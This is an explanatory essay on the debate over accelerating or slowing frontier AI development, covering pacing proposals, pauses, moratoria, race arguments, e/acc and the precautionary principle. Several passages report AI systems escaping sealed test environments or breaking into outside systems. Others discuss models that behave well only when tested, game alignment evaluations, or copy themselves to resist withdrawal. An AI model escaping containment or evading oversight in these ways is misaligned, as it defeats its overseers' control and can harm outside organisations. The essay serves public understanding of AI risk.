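# The accelerationist and precautionary cases on AI development, and whether a race makes slowing down impossible

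## What is the dispute about, and what would slowing down mean?

The dispute is about how fast companies and governments should build more capable AI systems, and whether anyone could slow the work down if they wanted to. Accelerationists hold that AI development should go as fast as possible, or at least that nobody should deliberately slow it. Their opponents take the precautionary view that grave or irreversible risks justify restraint before anyone has proved the harm. The dispute is mostly about frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time and the work of building the next ones.

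The term "accelerationism" predates the AI debate. In political philosophy, it covers a family of theories about intensifying the forces of capitalism to transform society, from French thinkers of the 1970s to the British philosopher Nick Land in the 1990s. Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is an online movement that began in 2022 and advocates unrestricted technological progress. Its name plays on effective altruism, a philanthropic movement in which worry about AI risk is common. A person can be an accelerationist about AI without any interest in the earlier theories or e/acc.

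In December 2026 three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, build the most capable models, with xAI and Meta also near the frontier and Chinese companies some way behind. Their pace became an urgent question because the models have begun to help build new models. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI models went from barely managing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at the major AI companies in only four years. They also do a growing share of the research. This could lead to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and build their own more capable successors. The fear is that AI could then improve faster than people can check it, leading to loss of control, where people can no longer correct or stop an AI system, perhaps on the way to superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds human ability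 in virtually all domains. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei dated a drastic speed-up to roughly the summer of that year and called for a slowdown, and the heads of rival companies joined his call within a day. Support for a slowdown had once come from AI sceptics, academics and opponents of local data centres, but by July co-founders and chief scientists of the leading labs were already taking up the cause, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

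### Is speed good, is there a race, is restraint possible?

Public argument about slowing down tends to mix three questions: whether fast development is good, whether developers and states are in fact racing (going faster than they would choose to if they had no rivals), and whether restraint is possible. Answering one does not settle the others. Elon Musk, who leads xAI, has said that he would "certainly slow down AI and robotics" if he could, as quoted by the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders in *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*. He has doubts both about the speed of development and about his ability to change it. In *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, Connor Martin, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, describes a more general form of this attitude across the industry, a "collective fatalism" which holds that somebody will sooner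 or later invent whatever can be invented. Conversely, a government might be able to halt AI development but think that doing so would be a terrible mistake.

The race argument ties these questions together in practice. It holds that slowing down is futile or harmful because rivals would carry on and win. In its strongest versions, winning means gaining a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals. Slowing down would be futile if another laboratory created the same dangers anyway, and harmful if it put power into worse hands. Amodei made a similar pair of claims in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), where he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". His three reasons were that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that AI has great benefits, and that people can build it safely. These reasons bear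 on whether a pause would be desirable, but they do not show that it would be infeasible, and the first assumes that authoritarian states would not pause too.

The evidence that AI companies are in a race is fairly direct, since their own employees describe one. In July 2026, 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, stating that every company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down unilaterally. Martin likewise judges that Anthropic and OpenAI each fear that the other would exploit a slowdown. The testimony about a race between states is weaker, because these employees can report on their employers' motives but can hardly report on the Chinese government's. Several of the proposals below depend on whether that government is set on reaching superintelligence first, which remains an open question.

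Slowing down might be possible in 2026 and impossible some years later. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, points out that frontier AI depends on large amounts of compute, the processing power used to train and run AI models, and that this compute comes from a very specific supply chain. He counts this as a significant source of leverage for anyone who wants to restrain development. That leverage may not last. *The Closing Window*, a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, identifies the spread of hardware, continued progress in algorithms and the release of catastrophically dangerous models as likely ways for that to happen. Release matters most for an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, because no authority can recall the copies.

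### Pacing, pauses and moratoria

Pacing means slowing the growth of AI capabilities, without stopping it, so that safety work can keep up. A pause is a temporary halt to training more capable models. A moratorium is a halt that a law or treaty imposes until stated conditions hold. People who favour one of these often reject the others, and much confusion comes from critics who argue against a pause when responding to people who advocate pacing.

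Amodei's plan of September 2026 is the best-known example of pacing. He wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Instead, companies would take adequate time to align and safeguard their models, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. The plan has no end date, applies to how fast frontier companies add capabilities, and divides the decision among three levels. Anthropic immediately committed to giving outside evaluators employee-like access. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law is an obstacle. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. In November he proposed legislation setting speed limits against full recursive self-improvement.

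How one would actually pace anything is less settled. The policy writer Anton Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, complains that no one knows what the word means in operation, and he separates three mechanisms:

- Input limits put fewer resources, such as compute, into developing new models.
- Safety gates require a model to clear set standards before development goes further.
- Speed limits allow only so much progress in a given time.

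Leicht would combine all three in sequence. He warns that input limits, the easiest to measure and to agree on, also seem fairly easy to game. People also disagree about how long a slowdown should last. Amodei speaks of gaining "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines pacing as controlling when AIs above a specified capability level appear within a given jurisdiction. This definition sets no limit on the length of the delay.

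OpenAI's halt in September 2026 is an example of a pause. An AI agent working on an information-retrieval task had exploited a gap in the network filtering of its sealed test environment and reached a public chatbot outside. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its newest generation of models and running them with tools, but kept ChatGPT and the public API running, the Beijing newspaper 北京商报 reported in *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026). OpenAI alone made the decision and would judge when to resume. Its condition was confidence in "additional safeguards", as quoted by Beaumont (2026) in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*. The halt lasted from September 20 to October 1, according to OpenAI's later account in *Managing frontier AI risk*. It was the company's second. In August, Heath (2026) had reported a similar halt in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, after an unreleased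 model escaped its test environment.

A moratorium takes that judgement away from the company. The bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026 would stop advanced AI development in the United States until a new federal regulator had set up rules and review procedures. Developers would then need federal approval before deploying advanced systems, and some violations could bring up to 20 years in prison, according to Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, who also considers the bill unlikely to pass Congress. The bill would also impose a stricter measure, a permanent ban on superintelligence. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary by Sanders and Casar, defines superintelligence to include systems that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks,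 and systems that someone could easily modify to do so. That is a lower bar than greatly exceeding people at virtually everything, so the ban would cover less capable systems than its name suggests.

### Slowing down alone and slowing down together

Any of these measures can be unilateral, with one company or country slowing down on its own, or mutual, with rivals slowing down together. Carlsmith divides the unilateral kind into two. A developer that is ahead can "burn a lead", using its extra time to work on safety without falling behind. A company six months ahead of its nearest rival has six months to use this way, and in a close race the leader has almost none. A developer can also drop out of the race and accept that it will fall behind. It might do this because it refuses to be the one that causes a catastrophe, or to ease the pressure on everyone else. It could still publish safety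 research, but the developers that stay in the race would go on creating the danger that led it to leave.

OpenAI's September halt was unilateral, since no rival had promised anything in return. But it lasted only eleven days, so it is weak evidence of whether a company would give up its position. Industry leaders usually offer to slow down only if others do too. The Sanders office cites Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, as willing to support a pause if he knew that other companies and countries were pausing too, and Amodei as "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down on similar terms. An executive who says this supports mutual restraint but declines to slow down alone, so it is nearly useless to report only that he "backs a slowdown".

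Mutual restraint requires a way to hold the parties to it. Carlsmith is comparatively optimistic about this within one country, because solving coordination problems that private actors will not solve themselves is an ordinary job of the state. No such authority exists between countries, and he is unsure that anyone should want one, given how much power it would hold. Treaties have to rely on verification, the means by which each party checks that the others comply. Lifland and colleagues argue that a slowdown by American companies would also hold back Chinese companies, which would have weaker American models to learn from and less advanced methods to steal. The size of this effect depends on how much of China's progress comes from American work.

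### The range of positions

Both sides include a range of positions. Among those who favor speed, effective accelerationists (e/acc) oppose restraint on principle, while the Trump administration is more pragmatic. Basu (2026) summarizes the administration's approach in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and letting companies police themselves. Even so, the accord that leading companies signed at the White House in September 2026 includes voluntary internal controls, voluntary independent audits and voluntary board oversight, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

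There are also accelerationist arguments for going slower. Rao (2026), in *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing*, argues that going slower would make progress smoother and, in the end, faster. Leicht makes a political argument that techno-optimists should most fear a panicked government taking AI away from Silicon Valley altogether, and that a moderate pace makes this less likely. He considers a pause a blunder because work would later resume from a worse position.

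People with different views on slowing AI development signed the July employees' letter. Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, printed it in full with the signatories' comments in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The signatories asked only that the US government support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development, and did not call for using them yet. One OpenAI signatory, writing as viemccoy, assured accelerationist followers that he did not favour stopping and would fight a permanent pause. Micah Carroll, also at OpenAI, signed because the world might soon urgently want a coordinated slowdown "or an indefinite ban on AI development". Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that campaigns against building superintelligence, objected that the wording was far too soft for a danger of this size.

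Eli Lifland, of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, wants a greater slowdown than Amodei does. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) advocates pausing AI research and development as soon as possible and then trying very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. Lifland would resume only if China's leadership proved determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as possible without losing. The two disagree mainly about how long safety work will take. Lifland thinks it needs many years, far longer than the American lead over China, so he considers a deal essential. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks very small, and he relies much less on a deal.

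MIRI researchers Scher, Abecassis and colleagues go further. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes a treaty that would halt dangerous advances in capability until development could proceed without the risks they fear, while still letting people use current, safe AI applications. Carlsmith wants the world to "build the brakes" for AI development whether or not it ends up using them. But he concedes that the downsides of restraint, above all the concentration of power, could outweigh the benefits of the available ways to slow down, even while a real risk of losing control remained.

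### Speeding up the defences

A different proposal is to change the order in which technologies arrive. In 2002, the philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced differential technological development, the idea that societies should try to delay harmful technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the harmful ones. He applied it to AI in *Superintelligence* (2014). Toby Ord gave the practical reason for it in *The Precipice* (2020), writing that it may be too difficult to prevent a risky technology but still feasible to speed up protection against it. The AI researcher Paul Christiano argued that growth must eventually level off at physical limits, so reaching them somewhat earlier makes little difference to the far future, but having the right protections by then could make a great deal.

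Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, turned this into a rival to e/acc called d/acc in his 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*. The "d" stands mainly for defence, but also for decentralization, democracy and differential. Buterin shares the accelerationists' enthusiasm for technology and their distrust of central control, but he would direct effort towards things that favour the defender, such as vaccines, cleaner indoor air, secure software and better ways of judging what is true online. D/acc does not exclude slowing down, since his January 2025 sequel also discussed a temporary, worldwide cut in available compute as a last resort.

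AI technologies are especially hard to sort into protective and dangerous ones. A model that finds software flaws helps both the engineers who repair them and the intruders who exploit them. Safety researchers also want capable models. Carlsmith puts much of his hope in AI systems that do alignment research, the work of making AI reliably act as people intend, and those systems need some of the same abilities that make rapid self-improvement possible. Holding back dangerous technologies also depends more on rivals than building protective ones does. A company can move staff and compute into security without anyone's agreement, but if it holds back a dangerous capability, its competitors may still build it.

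## Why do accelerationists say AI must be developed fast?

Accelerationists want AI to advance quickly for different reasons. Some think it would help people, while the founders of e/acc value the growth of intelligence itself, whether or not it is human. The arguments are also independent, so someone could reject the physics behind e/acc and still think that a pause would lead to many deaths or give too much power to whoever enforced it.

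### Technology as the source of growth

The best-known statement of the economic case is *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, whose firm invests in AI companies. He says economies grow through more people, more natural resources or better technology. Because populations in rich countries are shrinking and resource use has limits, he argues, only technology can sustain growth forever. He lists problems that inventions have solved, such as starvation (the Green Revolution), cold (indoor heating) and pandemics (vaccines). In his view, AI is a universal problem solver that could prevent deaths from causes such as car crashes and disease. He therefore argues that any slowing of AI "will cost lives", and he calls the resulting deaths "a form of murder".

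Citing the economist William Nordhaus, Andreessen also writes that the creators of a technology capture only about 2% of the value it produces, and everyone else gets the rest. If so, when someone holds a company back, society loses far more than the company does. He offers nuclear power as a warning. In 1973, President Nixon called for 1,000 nuclear plants by the year 2000. Andreessen blames the precautionary principle for the failure to build nuclear power on a large scale, which he considers perhaps the most catastrophic mistake Western society has made in his lifetime.

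Much of this is common ground. 404 Media's *Marc Andreesen Manifesto Says AI Regulation Is a Form of Murder* accuses him of fighting a strawman, since most reasonable people like technology in the abstract. A person can accept everything he writes about heating and vaccines and still doubt that it settles how fast to build a technology whose failures might be irreversible. Andreessen also applies the Nordhaus figure only to benefits and leaves out harms. A company that captures 2% of the benefits of its product would bear only a small part of the cost of a catastrophe, because nobody can collect more in damages than the company is worth, so its profits would understate the harm as well as the good.

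His strongest argument is about the harm of delay. If advanced AI would cure diseases, some people will die for every month the cures are delayed, and anyone who proposes a slowdown has to count those deaths. But the harm depends on the kind of slowdown. During a pause in training new models, hospitals and laboratories could keep using the existing ones, and may still have much to learn about how to use them.

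### e/acc and the "will of the universe"

Andreessen lists two founders of e/acc among the "patron saints" of techno-optimism. One of them, a pseudonymous Twitter user called Beff Jezos, announced the movement in May 2022, according to The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*. In December 2023 Forbes identified him as Guillaume Verdon, a Canadian physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google before founding Extropic, which develops computing hardware for AI.

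Verdon openly admits that he exaggerated. In a mid-2026 interview on Manifold, the physicist Steve Hsu's podcast, he explained that social media rewards extreme opinions, and that he had deliberately taken the position furthest from the prevailing worry about AI to counterbalance it. Not every e/acc slogan is therefore a considered view.

The founding document, *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* (2022), is more earnest. In it, Verdon and a co-founder who goes by bayeslord base the movement on the physicist Jeremy England's theory of dissipative adaptation. Living things take in free energy, the part of a system's energy that can do work, and turn it into waste heat. England found that matter driven by an outside source of energy is, other things being equal, more likely to end up in arrangements that dissipate more energy. Verdon and bayeslord infer that the universe favours life, then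 intelligence, then markets and civilisations, because these get better and better at capturing free energy. They want people to help this process along, which they call following the "will of the universe". They profess "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate", so they would be content for machines to carry it on.

On Manifold, Verdon proposed measuring what is good by how much free energy is captured. He prefers this measure to pleasure and pain because he thinks suffering has no objective meaning in physics. Progress then means moving up the Kardashev scale, which ranks civilisations by how much energy they use.

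*The predictive power of dissipative adaptation*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, accepts England's mathematics and disputes what e/acc draws from it. England built on a relation that the physicist G. E. Crooks published in 1999. It compares the probability of a process with the probability of the same process running backwards:

P(backward) / P(forward) = e^(−ΔS)

Here ΔS is the entropy that the forward process adds to its surroundings, in units of Boltzmann's constant. Billiard balls warm the cloth a little as they roll to a stop. The chance that this heat will set them rolling again is practically zero.

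England extended this relation to compare two possible end states of a driven system. An end state is more likely if the system dissipates more energy on average in reaching it, but also if the state is closer to thermal equilibrium, is easier to reverse, or can be reached by routes that dissipate more consistent amounts of energy. The e/acc founders rely only on average dissipation. The other three terms contain all the chemistry and biology of the system, and nobody can calculate them for anything as large as a planet.

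The essay's examples show that dissipation alone does little to distinguish living things from lifeless ones. A tree turns sunlight into heat, but so does the bare soil left after the tree dies and rots. Mercury has no life, yet it dissipates roughly as much solar energy in total as the Earth, because it is smaller but nearer the Sun. The theory also covers only systems that an outside force drives, and as far as anyone knows, nothing drives the universe as a whole.

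Even if physics did favour ever larger civilisations, it would not follow that anyone should want them. Nature also tended to kill infants, as the essay points out, and people were right to resist it. Nor does anyone need to campaign for a law of nature. If people can choose slower growth, then fast growth needs some other argument in its favour. Verdon says that nobody can stop progress, but also that fear could stop good futures from happening. He tries to reconcile the two by saying that people can at least avoid causing needless suffering along the way. But that means judging actions by the suffering they cause, which is the standard he had set out to replace with free energy.

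E/acc also includes a version of the race argument that does not depend on thermodynamics. Verdon tells people to "accelerate or die" because he predicts that groups that stop adapting will lose out to groups that carry on. That prediction may give people a reason to keep up with their rivals, but not to welcome the race.

### People alive today

In January 2026 Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of Mechanize, a start-up that builds training environments for AI models, defended acceleration for its benefits to the billions of people now living, not for any cosmic purpose. He argued that it would bring faster medical progress, higher incomes and a greater variety of goods.

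Barnett was answering Bostrom's argument in *Astronomical Waste*. A civilisation that spread through space could contain more than 10^23 human lives, so Bostrom concluded that even a tiny cut in the risk of extinction is worth more than any speed-up that would save billions of people today. Barnett replies that nobody can forecast over such periods. Experts disagree about what a housing policy will do in twenty years, and nobody would accept a ruinous war because it would pay off over the next billion years. He also argues that, while a huge asteroid might end intelligent life on Earth for good, AI systems that killed everyone would remain and could build a civilisation and settle other planets. Barnett would regard this as an absolute disaster for the eight billion people alive at the time, but he denies that it would waste the whole cosmic future.

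Leaving out the 10^23 figure, he weighs those eight billion lives against the lives that AI could save. He thinks the potential losses and gains grow together, because an AI able to invent the weapons in extinction scenarios could just as well cure ageing. He would accept a one-year delay if it cut the risk of extinction by ten percentage points, but he would reject a ten-year delay that cut it by one point, because he estimates that AI medicine might have saved nearly a billion of the people who would die in that decade. He favours acceleration because he thinks the risk is very low and doubts that delay would reduce it much.

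His point about forecasting also weakens his own case. A cure for ageing soon after advanced AI arrives is not an ordinary short-run prediction like next year's rents. Barnett stresses that medicine needs industries as well as ideas. He notes that no amount of research money in 1925 would have produced widespread MRI scanners, because nobody yet had the plants to liquefy helium on a large scale. He concludes that specialised medical AI will not be enough and that the world needs general-purpose AI workers. One could equally conclude that a year's delay in AI would delay cures by some unknown amount, which makes the harm from delay about as speculative as the risk he sets against it.

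The replacement argument also relies on the strong assumption that human extinction would be no worse than the deaths of everyone then alive, provided that machines carry on. Many people care what happens to their grandchildren and would not feel that AI successors made up for having none. Some also doubt that the successors would be conscious. Barnett thinks this doubt is confused, because he sees no reason why only biological matter could support a mind. Even if the successors were conscious, they could have aims that no human would find worthwhile.

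Barnett shows that the size of the future cannot alone settle whether to slow AI down. Those who want to slow it down also have to estimate how much risk that would remove. The case for slowing down may be different for someone who is eighty or seriously ill than for a child.

### Learning by building, and the overhang

Many accelerationists deny that delaying AI would make it any safer. Barnett argues that aeroplanes, lifts and anaesthesia became safer because people used them widely, things went wrong, and engineers fixed the faults in the next version. He doubts that long reflection or narrow laboratory tests could have done the same. He thinks AI is following this pattern, since successive language models have become better at doing what users want. He sees no evidence that their good behaviour is a pretence.

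Aviation supports the accelerationist case less than it seems to, because learning from use there included a long halt. After two crashes had killed 346 people, regulators around the world grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019, and the American authorities did not clear it to fly again until November 2020. The learning also relied on the crashes being limited in scale and on investigators being alive to study them, and nobody can assume either would be true if people lost control of an AI. Speed makes learning harder, too, because engineers need time to understand what went wrong with one model before they release the next. OpenAI's halt in September 2026 partly supports both sides. The company discovered the gap in its network filtering by running a powerful model, as Barnett would expect, and then stopped to add safeguards.

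The overhang argument is that a pause would build up a stock of compute, or of other unused means of progress, much larger than existing models have drawn on. If the world's stock of AI chips doubled every year and governments forbade larger training runs for three years, developers would have eight times as much compute when the ban ended, along with three years of better algorithms from smaller experiments. Progress that would have come in several steps, each with a chance to notice problems, could then come in one jump. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, used this reasoning in *Planning for AGI and beyond* in February 2023 to suggest that an earlier start would probably make the transition slower and safer. Later that year Nora Belrose, an AI researcher then at the non-profit EleutherAI, used it to argue against proposals for a pause. She added that a pause would also hold back safety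 researchers, because they learn by working on capable models.

The size of the jump would depend on what the pause covers. A rule that also limited chip production or the size of data centres would prevent much of the build-up. Even without such a rule, companies would have less reason to buy chips they could not use for training, though they would still want some to run existing models. Once the pause ended, a regulator could also let training runs grow by a fixed factor each year, much like the speed limits Leicht describes. Some of the jump would remain, because researchers can improve algorithms on modest machines, which makes algorithms harder to hold back.

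People who worry about spare compute, or an "overhang", should also want less of it. Yet in January 2025 OpenAI announced Stargate, a plan to invest $500 billion in AI infrastructure in the United States. The overhang is a good reason to reject a long pause that stops only training and then ends abruptly. It has little bearing on an eleven-day halt, or on pacing, which lets capabilities keep growing.

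### Who would hold the brakes?

Many accelerationists fear whoever would enforce limits on AI more than they fear AI. Hsu laid out the reasoning on Manifold, and Verdon agreed. A ban would have to cover the whole world, because if it left out even Singapore, Singapore could keep building and win. Whoever ran the ban would then decide which AI systems anyone could have. Verdon expects that position to attract people who want power for its own sake. In the worst case he imagines, one authority holds the only advanced AI and uses it to manufacture public consent, making democracy an illusion.

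The *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* argue, in engineering terms, that a hierarchy cannot tolerate corruption at its top. Andreessen adds the economist Friedrich Hayek's point that knowledge is scattered among the people closest to each transaction, so central planners never have enough of it. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Guillaume Verdon* (2023), Verdon called for a "separation of AI and state" because he feared that the government and the largest AI companies would form a cartel. Critics of the 2026 slowdown proposals were similarly suspicious of the companies' motives.

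But fast development also concentrates power. Verdon told Fridman that the supply of AI hardware already depended on a few firms: Nvidia dominates chip design, TSMC in Taiwan makes the chips, and ASML makes the lithography machines. Three years after that interview, three American companies build the most capable models. Verdon considers a large gap in capability between companies or countries the greatest danger. A race towards recursive self-improvement could open such a gap very quickly, and slowing the leaders would help to close it. Verdon's goal of spreading AI widely is therefore different from the goal of advancing it fast. He proposes open-source AI that stays close behind the leaders. He also doubts that any company will suddenly pull far ahead, but if he is wrong, his remedy may come too late.

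His views have softened a little. By 2026 he accepted some central control of AI in principle, as long as it was coarse. His model was the Federal Reserve, which makes one choice and leaves the rest to companies. He still thought that no regulation was best for now, and that China would secretly ignore any agreement to pause. But a single cap on the size of training runs would be about as coarse as a rule can get. His worry about power is a serious objection to having one body enforce a worldwide ban, and Carlsmith shares it. It is a much weaker objection to outside audits or a national limit on the pace of development, which courts and legislatures can check.

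### Denying the risk and accepting it

Accelerationists who agree about speed can disagree completely about the danger. Andreessen says people's fears are "unwarranted", and Barnett thinks AI is very unlikely to directly cause human extinction. Evidence could overturn both predictions.

Verdon refuses to give a probability. He said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that the future is too chaotic to calculate and that evolution has biased people towards imagining frightening outcomes. He also says the laws of physics make a better and grander future likely, but if the future is too chaotic to calculate, he should not be able to know this either. He expects the market to keep AI friendly because people run the systems they find useful, which he argues selects for helpfulness in the way that domestication turned wolves into dogs. That comparison holds only while people do the selecting. A reader's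 comment on *Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists* identifies this faith in markets as the main difference between the two camps. Fridman put to Verdon the opposite view of the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, who argues that natural selection favours AIs over humans.

At other times Verdon seems to accept the risk. Hsu suggested on Manifold that people worried about AI would welcome as much experimentation as possible if disaster for humans were first made very unlikely. Verdon answered that "you can't make that trade", because cutting off extreme outcomes would also cut off the great breakthroughs. Earlier in the interview he listed possible futures, from genetically altered humans to machines with no tie to humanity, and said he expected all of them and was at peace with that. Strong evidence that AI endangers people would give Andreessen and Barnett a reason to change their minds,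 but it would matter much less to someone who could regard a civilisation of machines as a success.

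## What is the precautionary case for slowing down?

Andreessen blames the precautionary principle for the nuclear plants that America never built. The principle comes from environmental law, and people use the name for two different rules. The weak one is Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at the 1992 UN Earth Summit. They agreed that where serious or irreversible damage threatens, "lack of full scientific certainty shall not be used as a reason" for postponing cost-effective measures against it. The rule doesn't specify how much governments should do, and "cost-effective" means they must still weigh the costs. People follow a similar rule when they insure a house that will probably never burn down.

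The strong form of the precautionary case shifts the burden of proof from the public to whoever proposes a risky activity. A group of scientists, lawyers and campaigners agreed on this rule in 1998 at Wingspread, a conference centre in Wisconsin. Applied strictly to AI, it would bar a company from training a more capable model until the company had shown that the model would do no grave harm.

### Sunstein's objection

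The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the strong form, a rule against taking unproven risks, forbids both action and inaction because both carry risks. A regulator who keeps an insufficiently tested drug off the market protects patients from its side effects, but other patients may die without it. A country that gives up nuclear power may burn more coal. Sunstein thinks people find the rule helpful only because they notice some of the risks and overlook the others. Andreessen's complaint that people will die if AI is slowed has the same form.

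The usual reply is that irreversible catastrophe is a special case. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered whether to develop a wild area when nobody yet knows how much it is worth. People who leave it alone can still develop it later, but people who develop it cannot change their minds. Waiting therefore has a value of its own, because it keeps both options open while people learn more. Suppose a technology has a probability *p* of causing a loss *L* that nobody can undo, that waiting costs *D*, and that, if the danger is real, waiting would expose it in time with probability *q*. Waiting is then worth its cost when

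p × q × L > D

If the chance of disaster is 5%, and a delay has one chance in five of exposing the danger, the delay removes one percentage point of risk. Two people can agree on the chance of disaster and still disagree about delay because they disagree about how likely a delay is to expose the danger. Barnett doubts that people would learn much by waiting, which puts that likelihood close to zero.

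Sunstein himself accepts a narrower principle for such harms, which he set out in *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006). This principle is hard to keep narrow, because if *L* is large enough, even a far-fetched story about disaster would justify any delay. In *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), the philosopher Stephen Gardiner proposed that people should give priority to avoiding the worst outcome only when the threat is realistic, they have no reliable probabilities, the worst outcome is unacceptable, and they care relatively little about what they might gain beyond what caution would secure. AI arguably meets the first three conditions, but the fourth is doubtful because someone with an incurable disease may care a great deal about the gains. Waiting is not fully reversible either, because people will die during a delay whom faster progress might have saved.

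### Why AI might be a special case

The precautionary argument about AI has three premises: capabilities are growing faster than the means of controlling them, some mistakes would be permanent, and clear warnings may come too late. If any of these is false, it might be enough to handle AI like other new technologies, by building it, watching it and fixing what goes wrong.

In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) argues that frontier companies invest too little in safety because falling behind would hurt them too much. He had just left that team and was about to join METR, an independent organisation that evaluates the safety of AI companies' systems.

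Control also lags behind because it is harder to measure than capability. A developer can easily check that a new model solves more programming problems than the last one. It is much harder to check whether the model would behave well if it could get away with behaving badly, because it may behave well only when it recognises a test. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), a METR researcher writing for herself, says that nobody has settled methods for measuring whether AI systems would try to undermine human control. Companies publish scores on alignment tests, but she points out that training may simply have taught the models to game them.

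Most AI mistakes can be corrected. For example, a company can withdraw a chatbot that gives bad medical advice. The second premise is about systems that could resist withdrawal, for example by copying themselves to computers their makers do not control. Nobody has had to deal with such a system, so this premise depends more on prediction than the others do.

There is already some evidence that warnings can come late. In four cybersecurity tests, Claude models broke into the real systems of outside organisations. The models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the open internet. One of the break-ins happened in January 2026, and Anthropic found it only in August, according to its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Its first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, had missed the relevant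 files. A later search of some 481 million found no further case as serious. The seven-month delay did little damage here, but it would matter more with a model that could use the time to hide or spread.

### The letter, the Statement and the book

In March 2023, a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published the first widely known demand for a pause, an open letter titled *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. The institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Developers would use the time to agree on shared safety rules, which outside experts would audit. The letter called for governments to impose a moratorium if the companies did not pause quickly. More than 30,000 people signed, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell.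 The letter put the burden of proof on developers by calling for powerful systems to be built "only once we are confident that their effects will be positive". This standard is close to the strong form of the precautionary principle, and is open to Sunstein's objection.

The pause did not happen. Musk signed the letter the same month he incorporated xAI, and companies went on to spend vast sums on larger training runs. A public appeal with no means of enforcement did not stop competing companies, but that is little evidence of what a law could do, because no government tried one. Accelerationists can also point out that developers have since built models far more capable than GPT-4 without a catastrophe. This is evidence against predictions that the next generation of models would bring disaster, but weaker evidence against the letter's request for time to prepare, since Cotra wrote in 2026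 that the science of measuring loss-of-control risk had barely begun.

Timnit Gebru and other researchers on the social effects of AI objected that the letter drew attention away from harms AI was already causing, such as discrimination and the exploitation of workers. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested part of this objection in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). In survey experiments with 10,800 people, reading about existential risk made participants more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms. The experiments measured public concern, however. Legislators and funders have limited time and money, so work on superintelligence may still leave them less of both for problems such as biased hiring software.

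In October 2025 the same institute published the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. The signatories included Bengio, his fellow AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, Prince Harry and the political strategist Steve Bannon. Unlike the letter's six-month pause, the prohibition had no fixed end date, and the Statement didn't specify how many scientists had to agree or who would judge whether they did. The prohibition was also narrower than the pause, because companies could keep building AI short of superintelligence.

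*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert et al., 2026) cites polling by the institute in which 64% of Americans said that nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. Two of the paper's seven authors work at the institute, but the paper notes that a Reuters/Ipsos poll corroborated the finding. In 2023, about 60% supported the six-month pause. Public support for caution therefore looks real, though perhaps shallow. Respondents give up nothing by agreeing that a dangerous technology should wait until it is safe, and fewer might agree if waiting meant later cures or a Chinese lead.

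The most extreme version of the argument is in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Yudkowsky had refused to sign the 2023 letter because he thought six months was far too short. He and Soares argue that engineers grow modern AI more than they design it. Training adjusts billions of numbers until the outputs score well, and nobody can tell from those numbers what the system will pursue once it is much more capable. They compare this with evolution, which gave people a taste for sugar because sugar supplied energy. People then invented calorie-free sweeteners, which satisfy the taste without supplying the energy. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to have equally unintended aims and to use the world's resources for them, which would kill everyone even if it had no hatred of people. They also argue that engineers would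 have to succeed on the first try, because methods that work on weak systems might fail on the first system strong enough to defeat humanity. The book therefore calls for a worldwide halt, under a treaty, to work that could lead to superintelligence.

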